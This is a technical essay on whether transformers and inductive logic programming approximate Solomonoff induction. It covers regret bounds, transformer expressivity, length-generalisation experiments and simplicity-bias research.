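# Transformers as general inducers, compared with inductive logic programming

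## What is a general inducer, and can any real system be one?

Induction is inference from observed cases to a rule, or to a prediction about cases not yet seen. A doctor reasons inductively when she has seen a drug bring down fifty fevers and expects it to bring down the next one. A program makes the same kind of inference when it takes in half a sentence and assigns probabilities to the next word. Most inductive systems handle a single domain. A spam filter, for example, learns only about e-mail. A general inducer would learn any computable regularity from data, with no domain fixed in advance.

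Transformers and inductive logic programming (ILP) both have some claim to be general inducers. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, learn from very large bodies of text and store what they learn in numerical weights. ILP searches for explicit logical rules. Judging either claim requires a standard, and the usual candidate is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run.

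The basic difficulty is that data never determine a single rule. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a man who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. He will expect 4 next, but a street numbered with 1 and then the primes would continue with 5, and endlessly many stranger rules fit the three numbers equally well. He cannot justify his expectation by pointing out that streets have been regular in the past, because that argument is itself inductive, a circularity identified by David Hume.

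Epicurus taught that one should keep every theory consistent with the data. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that this principle alone would make a wristwatch useless, because a watch that shows one o'clock is also consistent with its being three o'clock and the watch being two hours slow. William of Ockham's razor is the rule of choosing the simplest consistent theory, but it includes no measure of simplicity.

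### Prediction over all programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff combined the two maxims and supplied the missing measure. He treated every inductive problem as the continuation of a string of symbols (0s and 1s will do) and took computer programs as the hypotheses. Fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. The chance that the coin spells out a particular program p is 2^(−length(p)), where length is in bits. The chance that the machine's output begins with a string x is therefore

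M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

M is the universal prior. To predict, one conditions on what has appeared so far: the probability that the next symbol is 1 equals M(x1) divided by M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. As Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, explain, this is ordinary Bayesian inference with programs as hypotheses. Every program starts with a weight that depends on its length. A program whose output departs from the observed string drops out, and the survivors keep their relative weights. (Some programs fall silent after printing x, so the raw probabilities of 0 and 1 can sum to less than one; rescaling repairs that.)

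Simplicity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on the fixed machine. A string of one thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a random thousand-digit number can't be printed by a program much shorter than the number itself. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given another string y as input. It is small if y contains most of the structure of x, so whether an object counts as simple depends on what is already known.

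For example, suppose the string so far is 0101 and, for simplicity, only two programs fit it. A 5-bit program, "repeat 01", continues with 0. A 12-bit program, "print 0101, then ones", continues with 1. Their weights are 2^(−5) and 2^(−12), a ratio of 128 to 1, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 128/129. Both programs print the four observed symbols, so the ratio comes entirely from the prior.

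Now suppose that the longer program is the true one and a 1 appears. The standard score is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Here the loss is log2(129), or about 7 bits. The 1 rules out the short program, so the long one now holds all the weight, and in this two-program world there are no further losses. A predictor's regret is its extra log loss compared with a reference predictor on the same data. Using the long program from the start would have produced no loss, so the regret relative to it is also about 7 bits, which matches the difference in length between the two programs (12 minus 5).

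That match is an instance of a general fact, which Sterkenburg (2026) derives in one line in *Solomonoff Induction*. If a predictor mixes many hypotheses and one of them has prior weight w, the mixture gives any string at least w times the probability that this hypothesis gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's regret relative to the hypothesis is at most −log w for strings of any length. Under Solomonoff's weights, the regret relative to any computable predictor is at most the number of bits it takes to specify that predictor on the chosen machine.

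Log loss also links prediction to compression. The description length of a hypothesis and its data is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to state the data given the hypothesis. The second number is almost exactly the hypothesis's total log loss on the data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) notes that a standard coding method can use a predictor with a total loss of L bits to store the data in at most L + 2 bits.

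Solomonoff's own guarantee applies to data drawn from a computable probability distribution μ that the predictor doesn't know. At each step, the error is the squared difference between the probabilities M and μ assign to the next symbol, summed over all possible symbols. Over an infinite stream, the expected total error is at most K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. Because this bound is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero, so M's predictions converge on the true probabilities. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 693. Predicting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5 adds 0.02 to the total, so errors at least that large can occur on at most about 35,000 steps on average.

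When the source is a deterministic program of N bits, the remaining weight falls by at least half each time the favoured symbol is wrong. The true program always keeps its weight of 2^(−N), so there can be at most N wrong guesses.

The guarantee limits the total prediction error but not when the errors occur. A program that prints a million 0s and then switches to 1s is short, because the number one million takes few bits to write, and nothing in the first million symbols rules it out. Even an ideal inducer can therefore make a large error very late. Hutter (1999), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, accordingly treats Solomonoff's theorem as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. For short or very complex sequences, the bound may be larger than the maximum error the predictor could make over the whole sequence.

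### What no computable predictor can do

The convergence theorem assumes a computable source, and nobody knows whether nature is one. Sterkenburg distinguishes two meanings of "universal". A universal predictor can be reliable, meaning that it converges on the truth whenever the truth is computable, or optimal, meaning that it does about as well as any computable predictor on any data. The second meaning is more attractive because the regret bound supports it without assuming anything about the world, and because people who build predictors can only choose among computable methods, even if nature is not computable.

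M is not one of those methods. Calculating M(x) would require running every program, and no procedure can tell in general which programs that have printed nothing so far will eventually print something. A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, and each new estimate is at least as close as the last. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values. Estimates of the ratio converge in the limit, but a later one may be further from the true value than an earlier one. A predictor used in practice has to stop at some point, and Sterkenburg observes that a computable rule for stopping yields a computable predictor, which is no longer universal.

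The choice of machine is in effect a choice of prior. The example assumed program lengths of 5 and 12, but on a machine with a built-in instruction for "0101, then ones" the lengths could swap, and the probability of 1 after the same four symbols would be 128/129. The theory's defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so a string's complexities on two machines differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that every string has a complexity of 1 on some machine. They regard such machines as pathological and propose using only "natural" ones, which have short interpreters for each other, but they admit that the search for the most natural machine is circular. Sterkenburg objects that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on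 which their predictions never converge.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a deeper obstacle in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's programme for a logic of induction. He showed that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence that it fails to learn. At each step, we compute the probability that the predictor gives to 1 as the next symbol, then write 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the actual symbol a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit on every symbol, while the program that generates the sequence loses nothing.

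Solomonoff induction escapes this only because it is not computable. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, finds that relaxing the notion of "computable" does not bring the ideal predictor and its competitors into the same class. M does belong to a suitably relaxed class, but the conditional probabilities needed for prediction do not, and each further relaxation allows a new version of Putnam's construction. An architecture can still be universal, even though no single computable method is. Mixing a set of hypotheses by Bayes' rule is a universal architecture because, for every computable hypothesis, some instance of it includes that hypothesis and will converge on it, but no single computable instance includes them all. The same is true of the approach Putnam preferred, which accepts the first hypothesis on a list that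 fits the data.

How much a finished system fails to learn depends on its complexity. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, allowed predictors unlimited computing time and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making errors on it. Even then, Putnam's construction gives, for every predictor, a sequence that it gets wrong at every step, and the complexity of that sequence exceeds the predictor's own by at most a constant. A predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n itself.

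A predictor of nearly that size exists. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever, runs all the candidates in parallel until that many have produced enough output, and predicts with one whose output matches the data. Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences, but not every sequence up to a high level of complexity. For example, "always predict 0" learns any random string followed by an infinite run of 0s. Legg also shows that past a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what can be proved about powerful predictors, so no general inducer can be short, elegant and fully analysable.

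A network with a billion 16-bit weights has a description of up to 16 billion bits. That leaves room for a great deal of generality, but it is no evidence that the network is general. The sequence that defeats such a network at every step may be nearly as complex as the network itself, and there is little reason to think anyone would meet it by accident.

### Why real data are easier than the worst case

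The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning look even more discouraging. David Wolpert's version states that every learner has 50% accuracy on unseen examples, averaged over all possible two-way classification problems. Another version states that every learner does badly on some task that another learner does perfectly. People often cite these results to argue that each problem needs a method designed for it.

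Goldblum and colleagues reply that an average over all possible problems is an average over noise. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. They prove a version of the theorem in these terms. If the labels of a data set are uniformly random, the data contain no regularity to find, so with high probability no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing once the data set is large enough.

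Real data are different, and the same group measured the difference by training networks on public collections of tables and images and using them to compress the labels. The total size included the network, the decoding program and the remaining errors. For most of the tables and both image collections, it was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. The group also rearranged tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into image form and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still generalised, even though the tables had no spatial structure, and mathematical guarantees accounted for most of their accuracy.

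This is good evidence that one learner can serve many domains. But the evidence comes from problems that someone thought worth posing, since public repositories hold few data sets of pure noise, and the learner still needs assumptions. Sterkenburg draws a stricter conclusion from similar findings about neural networks, namely that a preference for simple functions is one bias among many and that the useful work is to say which data suit it.

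Sterkenburg also objects to calling such networks approximations of Solomonoff induction, because for any computable method one can pick a machine and finite limits under which the method qualifies. Solomonoff drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same observation. Young and Witbrock (2024) recall in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* that he held that almost every method of induction approximates his own, and that this gives critics an ideal to measure against. Sterkenburg's objection is enough to reject the label, but it has less force against measurements if researchers fix the machine and the class of patterns before looking at the results.

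Generality is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on how wide a class of regularities a system can learn, and on how many bits and how much computing time and data it needs to learn them.

### Transformers, logic programs and four tests

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each turned into a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted sum of information from other positions, which is added to what that position already holds. The weights depend on the content, and in a language model the information comes only from earlier positions. A small network then transforms each position separately. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce log loss on the training data.

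Such a system performs induction both during training and when it processes a prompt. Training-time induction is what the network infers from its training data and stores in its weights. In-context induction is what the trained network infers from its prompt, with the weights unchanged. For example, a model trained on many strings that turn to ones after 0101 may immediately give 1 a high probability, by training-time induction. A model without that training might reach the same prediction by in-context induction, after three examples of the pattern in its prompt.

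Young and Witbrock state separate hypotheses for training and for context, because Solomonoff's original scheme has no training phase. Joining all the training examples into one long string would add information about their order that the data set never contained, as Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. He instead spreads weight over universal machines. A data set shifts that weight towards machines on which its sequences have short programs, and the updated mixture predicts the next sequence. In this picture, training selects the machine and the context then selects a program to run on it. The complexity of the source bounds the total excess error, so the average excess error per example falls to zero as the data set grows. Young also proves that this two-level scheme gives the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction.

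Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning that searches for logical rules. Given positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge (facts and rules supplied in advance), an ILP system looks for a hypothesis that, together with the background knowledge, entails all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. How general the system is depends on what the user supplies. The language bias restricts which rules the system may consider, and so determines what it can learn. The background knowledge has the same role as the extra input in conditional complexity, because useful concepts supplied in advance shorten rules that would otherwise be long.

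Both kinds of system can be compared with the ideal on four tests, all of which appear in the 0101 example. Breadth of hypotheses comes first, because a learner that cannot represent an equivalent of "print 0101, then ones" has no alternative hypothesis to switch to when the ones arrive. A transformer's breadth depends on what the network can compute and what training can find, while an ILP system's depends largely on its language bias.

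A learner should also prefer simple hypotheses among those that fit. The 128-to-1 ratio quantifies this preference. Every predictor favours short descriptions under some code, so testing for the preference is informative only if the measure of simplicity comes from outside the system.

To update correctly when the 1 appears, a learner must reduce the weight of "repeat 01" to zero. When hypotheses give probabilities instead of certainties, it must change each hypothesis's weight in proportion to the probability that hypothesis gave the new symbol. A learner with a sensible prior can still shift its weights too slowly or too far.

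The remaining test is bounded regret, which means that the system's total extra loss over the best hypothesis in a stated class should level off, as it does at 7 bits in the example, rather than climb by a bit per symbol, as in Putnam's construction. The test needs only the system's outputs, so it applies to a network whose inner workings nobody understands, though a finite experiment can show only that regret has levelled off so far. ILP requires an adjustment because rules that answer yes or no have no useful log loss until someone attaches probabilities to them. The closest simple measure is the number of wrong answers on new examples.

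## Which rules can a transformer represent, and which can it learn to run?

The first of the four tests is breadth of hypotheses. Three claims about a transformer and a rule are easily confused: that some setting of the weights makes the network follow the rule, that training finds such a setting, and that the trained network still follows the rule on inputs longer than any in its training data (length generalisation). Most theorems about transformers prove only the first claim, which is not enough for a general inducer.

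Parity is a simple rule that illustrates the difference between the three claims. A string of bits has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and parity 0 otherwise, so 1011 has parity 1. A person can compute it by reading from left to right and flipping a switch at every 1. The switch is the only memory needed, however long the string is.

### What one pass can compute

In a single pass, a transformer processes every position at once, layer by layer, rather than going from left to right. Its designers fix the number of layers in advance, so a ten-layer network performs ten rounds of computation whether the input has ten bits or ten thousand. A longer input only adds work to each round. Many processors can share the work within a round, which makes training fast, but a long chain of dependent steps may not fit into the available rounds.

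A transformer can represent parity because parity reduces to counting. If attention weights every position equally, it produces the average of the bits, which is 3/4 for 1011. Multiplying by the length gives the number of 1s, here 3, and the small network that follows attention only has to turn odd counts into 1 and even counts into 0. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that one layer is enough. In the simplest construction, the small network's output zigzags between 0 and 1 as the count rises, with a separate bend for each count, so a network with bends for counts up to 40 is unreliable at 41. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) credits Chiang and Cholak with another construction.

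Complexity theorists study the limits of a single pass by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each gate can test whether at least k of its inputs are 1. "Uniform" TC⁰ also requires that one program with very little memory can print the circuit for any input length, which prevents anyone from building answers into the circuits for particular lengths.

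*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that uniform TC⁰ circuits can reproduce any one-pass transformer with log precision. Log precision means that the bits used for each number inside the network grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, which is about enough to give each position its own index (11 bits for 2,048 tokens). *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result to precision far beyond practical levels.

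Tracking swapped cups is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. The task is to work out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of instructions, each of which swaps two cups. A person can do this while remembering only the current arrangement. Liu and colleagues show that no log-precision transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can do it in one pass for lists of every length, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that most theorists think is larger. Under a similar assumption, such a transformer also cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly.

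These results apply to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a real model may still handle short lists of swaps correctly. Merrill and Sabharwal also exclude models that condition on their own earlier output, as today's language models do when they write out their reasoning.

### How intermediate steps add power

In a chain of thought, the model generates intermediate tokens before its answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. For 1011, the model can write the running parity after each bit, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1. Each token depends only on the previous token and the next bit of the input, so a four-row table is enough to define the rule for strings of any length. The remaining difficulty is locating the next bit. The same method works for the five cups if the model writes down the arrangement after each swap.

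*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it takes. Its limit for about log n steps is slightly looser than the one in the table, which comes from a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

| Intermediate steps on an input of n tokens | What log-precision transformers can compute |
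|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every rule that needs a fixed amount of memory, including the five cups, but nothing that takes a Turing machine much more than n² steps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

The proof has a transformer imitate a Turing machine. A transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records the machine's state, the symbol just written and the direction the head moved. To take the next step, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head. It adds up all past moves to get the head's position, finds the most recent step when the head was there, and copies the symbol written then.

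Attention complicates this because it computes averages instead of sums. Position 3 appears as 3/10 after ten steps and as 3/20 after twenty. The solution uses layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed overall size. The lists (3/10, 1/10, −3/10, −1/10) and (3/20, 1/20, −3/20, −1/20) differ only in scale, so rescaling makes them identical. Two rescaled lists have an inner product of exactly 1 if they encode the same position and less than 1 otherwise, which lets attention find the match.

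Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers allowed r(n)^(1+ε) chain-of-thought steps can solve problems that transformers allowed only r(n) steps cannot, for any ε > 0 and any reasonable r(n) of at least n. For example, some problem can be solved with about n^1.01 steps but not with about n. Solomonoff's mixture includes programs of every running time, so any cap on a transformer's steps excludes some of the mixture's hypotheses.

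### What the Turing-completeness proofs assume

Without a cap, transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that suitable weights exist for any computation a Turing machine can perform. This includes simulating any other Turing machine, so a single set of weights could in principle run any program written in the prompt.

Early proofs assumed unlimited numerical precision and hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position or positions. Merrill and Sabharwal needed only log precision, but they still assumed an idealised attention that weights the top-scoring positions equally, and they slightly generalised layer normalisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that covers softmax attention, which real models use, at log precision.

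That proof still assumes an unlimited number of steps and precision that grows with the input, whereas real models store numbers in a fixed 16 or 32 bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if precision stays constant while inputs grow, one-pass transformers fall into a weaker class, AC⁰, whose circuits cannot even compute a majority vote. They also report that transformers with about log n intermediate steps remain in AC⁰.

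A model with a fixed context window has finitely many possible configurations, so strictly speaking it is not Turing-complete. A laptop has the same limit, but people reasonably call it a general-purpose computer because its owner can add storage when a job needs more. The comparison is fair only if a transformer can also use storage outside its window.

### What training finds

Existence proofs left open what training would find, and an experiment on that question had discouraging results. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks rules by the memory a machine needs to apply them: a fixed amount for regular tasks, a stack for context-free tasks, and a tape about as long as the input for context-sensitive tasks. Training strings had at most 40 symbols, and test strings had 41 to 500.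 Each architecture's score was its best accuracy over ten random starts, and 90% counted as success.

Transformers succeeded on two tasks, a sorting task (91.9%) and one that only requires comparing the first symbol with the last (96.4%). On parity they scored 52.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Simple recurrent networks, which read from left to right and carry a state from one symbol to the next, scored 100% on parity and on the three other regular tasks. Recurrent networks with an added tape scored 100% on binary addition, compared with 54.3% for transformers.

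The poor parity score is evidence about length generalisation, not about what transformers can represent, because weights that compute parity exist and the networks had enough capacity to fit their training data perfectly. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the failure came from the position codes, which tell a transformer where each token is. On a string-reversal task, first-layer activity looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at 150. None of the five kinds of position code they tried solved the problem. They also required the main set of networks to answer without feeding outputs back in, so those networks had no intermediate steps. The results are therefore good evidence about small transformers that answer at once, but much weaker evidence about models that write out their work.

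Transformers can also get the right answers at training lengths without following the left-to-right rule. Liu and colleagues studied finite automata, machines that have a fixed set of states and change state at each symbol. They call a network a shortcut if it gives the same answers as the automaton with far fewer layers than there are symbols. A shortcut combines the symbols' effects before applying them to any state. For example, a switch might read 1011, where 1 means "flip" and 0 means "keep". The first pair combines to "flip", the second pair to "keep", and the two results to "flip", so a switch that starts at 0 ends at 1. Four symbols take two rounds of pairing, and 1,024 symbols take ten.

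Shortcuts of this logarithmic depth exist for every finite automaton, including the five cups. Many automata also have shortcuts whose depth does not depend on the length of the input, because they can be broken down, by a theorem of algebra, into counters and resettable memory cells. The theorem gives no practical way to find these shortcuts, but Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training reached shortcuts on many kinds of automata. The trained shortcuts were brittle and did poorly on unseen lengths. When the group instead trained networks to write out intermediate states, with attention biased towards recent tokens, the networks learned the step-by-step rule.

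A shortcut and a step-by-step rule can agree on every string of up to 40 bits and disagree at 41. Which one is learned from the shorter strings depends on the learner's biases, including any preference that gradient descent has for simple rules.

### When a learned rule extends to longer inputs

The evidence supports an informal account of length generalisation, in which a transformer tends to extend a rule to longer inputs when the long problem breaks into steps that each resemble steps from training. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) see this principle in earlier successes. Hou and colleagues (2024), for example, had transformers write out computations in which each step mostly copies the previous state and makes a small local change. Other groups improved performance on long sums by giving matching digits related position codes.

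Writing out steps does not by itself satisfy the condition. The transcript for the parity of 10,000 bits is 20,000 tokens long, counting the input, and a model trained on short strings has not been trained to find the next bit that far back.

A method called PENCIL avoids this problem by managing the context much as a programming language manages function calls. The model marks the start of a sub-computation, works through it and writes the result. Ordinary software then deletes the intermediate steps and keeps the result, so the context grows with the memory a computation needs rather than its running time.

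They combined PENCIL with MicroPy, a small Turing-complete language they designed, and trained a transformer with 59.5 million parameters to predict single execution steps. The training steps came from randomly generated programs whose full traces had at most 128 lines. They tested the model on 252 human-written programs that copied and flipped bits, added and multiplied binary numbers of up to ten bits, and checked or solved small logic puzzles. The model predicted every token correctly, even though the longest test trace had 7,552 lines, about 60 times the training limit.

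This is much stronger evidence than anything available in 2022 that training can find weights for a general-purpose interpreter. It also fits the informal account well, because each long computation was a sequence of short, familiar steps. The largest test input had 2,197 tokens, well within the 4,096-token training window. The experiment used one training run and did not test programs whose working memory exceeds the window.

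The result also depended on careful training data. The group predicted which kinds of step might be rare and made sure the data included them. In one comparison run, the training data had few long memory updates, and the model got one name wrong when copying a list of 52 entries. In another, the data had no examples of procedures that take no arguments, and the model made seven wrong predictions over 3,544 lines, enough to make the whole program fail. A user who doesn't know in advance which steps will matter can't prepare the data this way.

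Running a program is also a different task from inferring one. The MicroPy model was given the program in its input, and during training it had to induce only the interpreter's small set of moves from worked examples. A general inducer has to infer the program from the program's output. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers on program outputs alone, and these models did poorly on sequences longer than those in training.

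### Frozen networks with a programmable input

A transformer can also hold its rule in its input embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, froze the inner weights and varied only this table. They constructed a frozen network that, given the right table, exactly reproduces any transformer with the same number of layers and the same number of attention heads per layer. Random inner weights also work, with probability 1. The frozen network is like a universal machine that runs the table as its program.

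With H heads in each of L layers, the construction needs a list of numbers for each token that grows in proportion to H^L, which is about 9 trillion for 12 layers of 12 heads each. Liu, Andoni and Hsu also prove that any method that copies the original network's attention patterns needs lists of at least H^(L/2) numbers, or about 3 million in this case. The frozen network is universal only over transformers of a given size, not over all programs. The theorem also does not hold for standard layer normalisation, which depends on the average and spread of the whole list and so changes when the list gets longer.

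The group then tested whether training only the embedding and the final output layer could find good tables. On strings of up to 60 parentheses, the constructed network identified balanced strings with 100% accuracy, and random networks reached 94.4%. On a task that required two successive look-ups in a sequence, the constructed network scored only 33.2% and random networks 30.5%, where guessing gives 20%. These scores rose to 100% and 85.7% after the group added layer normalisation and residual connections (which carry each layer's input forward unchanged). The theorem covers the original design but not this modified one.

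## Does training a transformer favour simple explanations?

The second of the four tests is simplicity bias, a learner's preference for simpler hypotheses among those that fit the data. Solomonoff induction has this bias by construction, but nobody builds a preference for short programs into a transformer. Training only reduces log loss, and a large network can usually fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, most of which would generalise badly. One explanation for why networks generalise anyway is that simple functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones.

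### The volume argument

A random choice can favour short programs even without a built-in preference for them. Suppose a machine reads a 20-bit tape and ignores everything after the end of its program. The 5-bit program "repeat 01" leaves 15 bits free, so 2^15 different tapes start with it. The 12-bit program "print 0101, then ones" leaves 8 bits free, so 2^8 tapes start with it. A tape picked at random is therefore 128 times as likely to start with the first program as the second. Solomonoff's weights give the same ratio.

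Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss the same argument for networks in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, with weights in place of the tape. If a function needs only a few of a network's neurons and the rest are switched off, many of the remaining weights can take almost any value without changing the output. Simple functions therefore correspond to many more weight settings than complex ones. If we draw weights at random and keep only the draws that fit the data, most of the draws we keep should compute simple functions. Lucius, who proposed the argument, calls it an oversimplified story, and whether real networks behave this way is an empirical question.

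In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested for this bias in a network small enough to sample. The network took 7 bits as input and output 0 or 1, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew random weights up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly not have seen any function twice. But some appeared repeatedly, and all the frequent ones were simple by a standard compression measure applied to their 128 outputs.

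The group estimated from a curve fitted to the counts that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion samples directly cover only about ten of those, so the rest is extrapolation. They also argued theoretically that an output with complexity K has a probability of at most about 2^(−aK+b), where a and b depend on the network. This formula describes the form a bias must take but doesn't prove that a given network has one.

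A network could have a bias towards simple functions and still generalise for some other reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by weakening the bias. They used ten-layer networks with the tanh activation function, for which a wider spread of random starting weights makes complex functions more likely. They trained networks with a spread of 1 and a spread of 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with a spread of 8, which had the weaker bias, did much worse on simple target functions, and both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than guessing.

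Mingard and colleagues found that the strongly biased network gave nearly equal weight to each level of complexity. The weakly biased network gave most of its weight to complex functions, even though it gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if each has a probability of about 2^(−K), every level of complexity is equally likely overall. With a slightly weaker penalty of 2^(−0.9K), the functions at K = 100 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those at K = 0.

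The second experiment changed the bias but kept the architecture and data the same, so it is good evidence that the bias causes the generalisation. Both experiments used fully connected networks on very small problems. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 images. Neither group tested transformers. The closest evidence comes from Goldblum and colleagues, who found that even randomly initialised language models favour low-complexity sequences.

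### From weights to programs

The volume argument uses "simple" loosely. To connect it to Solomonoff induction, one would have to show that the volume of weights that implement a function depends on the length of the shortest program for it. Lucius Bushnaq outlined such a proof in a blog post, *Proof idea*. He considered an idealised learner that starts with a uniform prior over a transformer's weights and updates by Bayes' rule, and he made six claims:

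1. Solomonoff's error bound still holds when the task is to predict labels from inputs rather than to continue a single string.
2. The bound nearly survives if the learner considers only programs up to some fixed length, as long as the true source has a shorter program than that.
3. If the programs also have limited time and memory, the learner still predicts about as well as any program within those limits. Its extra loss is at most that program's length in bits.
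4. Switching to another universal machine adds only a fixed cost, plus a modest increase in time and memory.
5. A transformer that feeds its outputs back in as inputs is equivalent to a universal machine with limited time and memory, and its weights serve as the program.
6. Bayesian learning over a transformer's weights is therefore a resource-bounded form of Solomonoff induction.

Bushnaq expected the first four to follow from known results or standard methods. The third assumes that some efficient program predicts the data well, but not every source with a short description has such a program. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator, for example, is a short program that stretches a secret key into a long string. According to *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), any efficient model that predicts the generator's output at least as well as a coin flip must itself be essentially a coin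 flip.

The fifth claim was harder than he expected. Existing proofs used idealised attention and did not show what he needed, so he made his own construction. Critics focused on the sixth claim.

### The objection from continuous weights

In the comments, a researcher in singular learning theory argued that the sixth claim does not follow from the others. Singular learning theory is the mathematics of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings produce the same function. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how fast the volume of weights that fit well enough shrinks as the tolerated error falls. Halving the tolerated error divides the volume by about 2^λ. For example, if the error is w² for a single weight w, the error is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. In the ordinary case,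 each of d weights adds 1/2, so λ is d/2. A weight that has no effect on the output adds nothing.

One objection is that program length enters the regret bound for mixtures only because Solomonoff chose a prior that depends on it. The bound itself is minus the logarithm of a hypothesis's prior probability. When a transformer's weights are continuous, no single setting has positive probability, so this bound doesn't apply, and the total excess error after n observations is roughly λ log n plus a constant. A prior based on program length would affect only the constant. If λ is 50 and the program is 100 bits long, then after a million observations the first term is about 1,000 bits, while the program's length contributes only 100. If the weights have finite precision, the mixture bound applies again, but it holds for any prior and has no built-in connection to program length.

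Bushnaq replied that the connection comes from the architecture. A few layers of a transformer can simulate a universal machine while the others store its program. Each bit saved in the program leaves some weights free, so a uniform prior over weights already favours short programs. By his calculation, the program's length is multiplied by the number of bits per weight, so the product does not shrink to a constant as precision increases. He expected a factor proportional to log n to replace the number of bits per weight in the continuous case.

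The two then largely agreed on a weaker claim, that program length gives an upper limit on the learning coefficient, after allowing for a constant factor and the overhead of simulating the machine. Program length does not also give a lower limit, because a transformer may be able to make the same predictions in a way that has a lower learning coefficient than simulating a computer. Bushnaq accepted that his original description of the learning coefficient as "sort of" program length was misleading.

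### The bound of September 2025

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, later proved a bound that does not involve program length. For any weight setting w\* and any tolerance ε, the Bayesian learner's regret relative to w\* after N predictions is at most C + Nε bits. Here C is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of weight space whose log-probabilities match those of w\* to within ε on every possible input.

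The proof extends the one-line argument for mixtures. Every setting in the matching region gives the N observed labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w\* gives them. The region has a fraction 2^(−C) of the prior, so the mixture gives the labels at least 2^(−C−Nε) times their probability under w\*. Taking logarithms bounds the regret by C + Nε bits. If the region has 2^(−100) of the prior at a tolerance of 0.001 bits, the regret after 10,000 predictions is at most 110 bits.

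Unlike standard singular learning theory, this bound does not assume that all inputs come independently from one distribution, so it covers a classifier that learns from outdoor photographs of animals and then sees indoor ones. It limits only the total regret, so all 110 bits could come from the indoor photographs, and it applies only if the learner keeps updating on the labels of those photographs.

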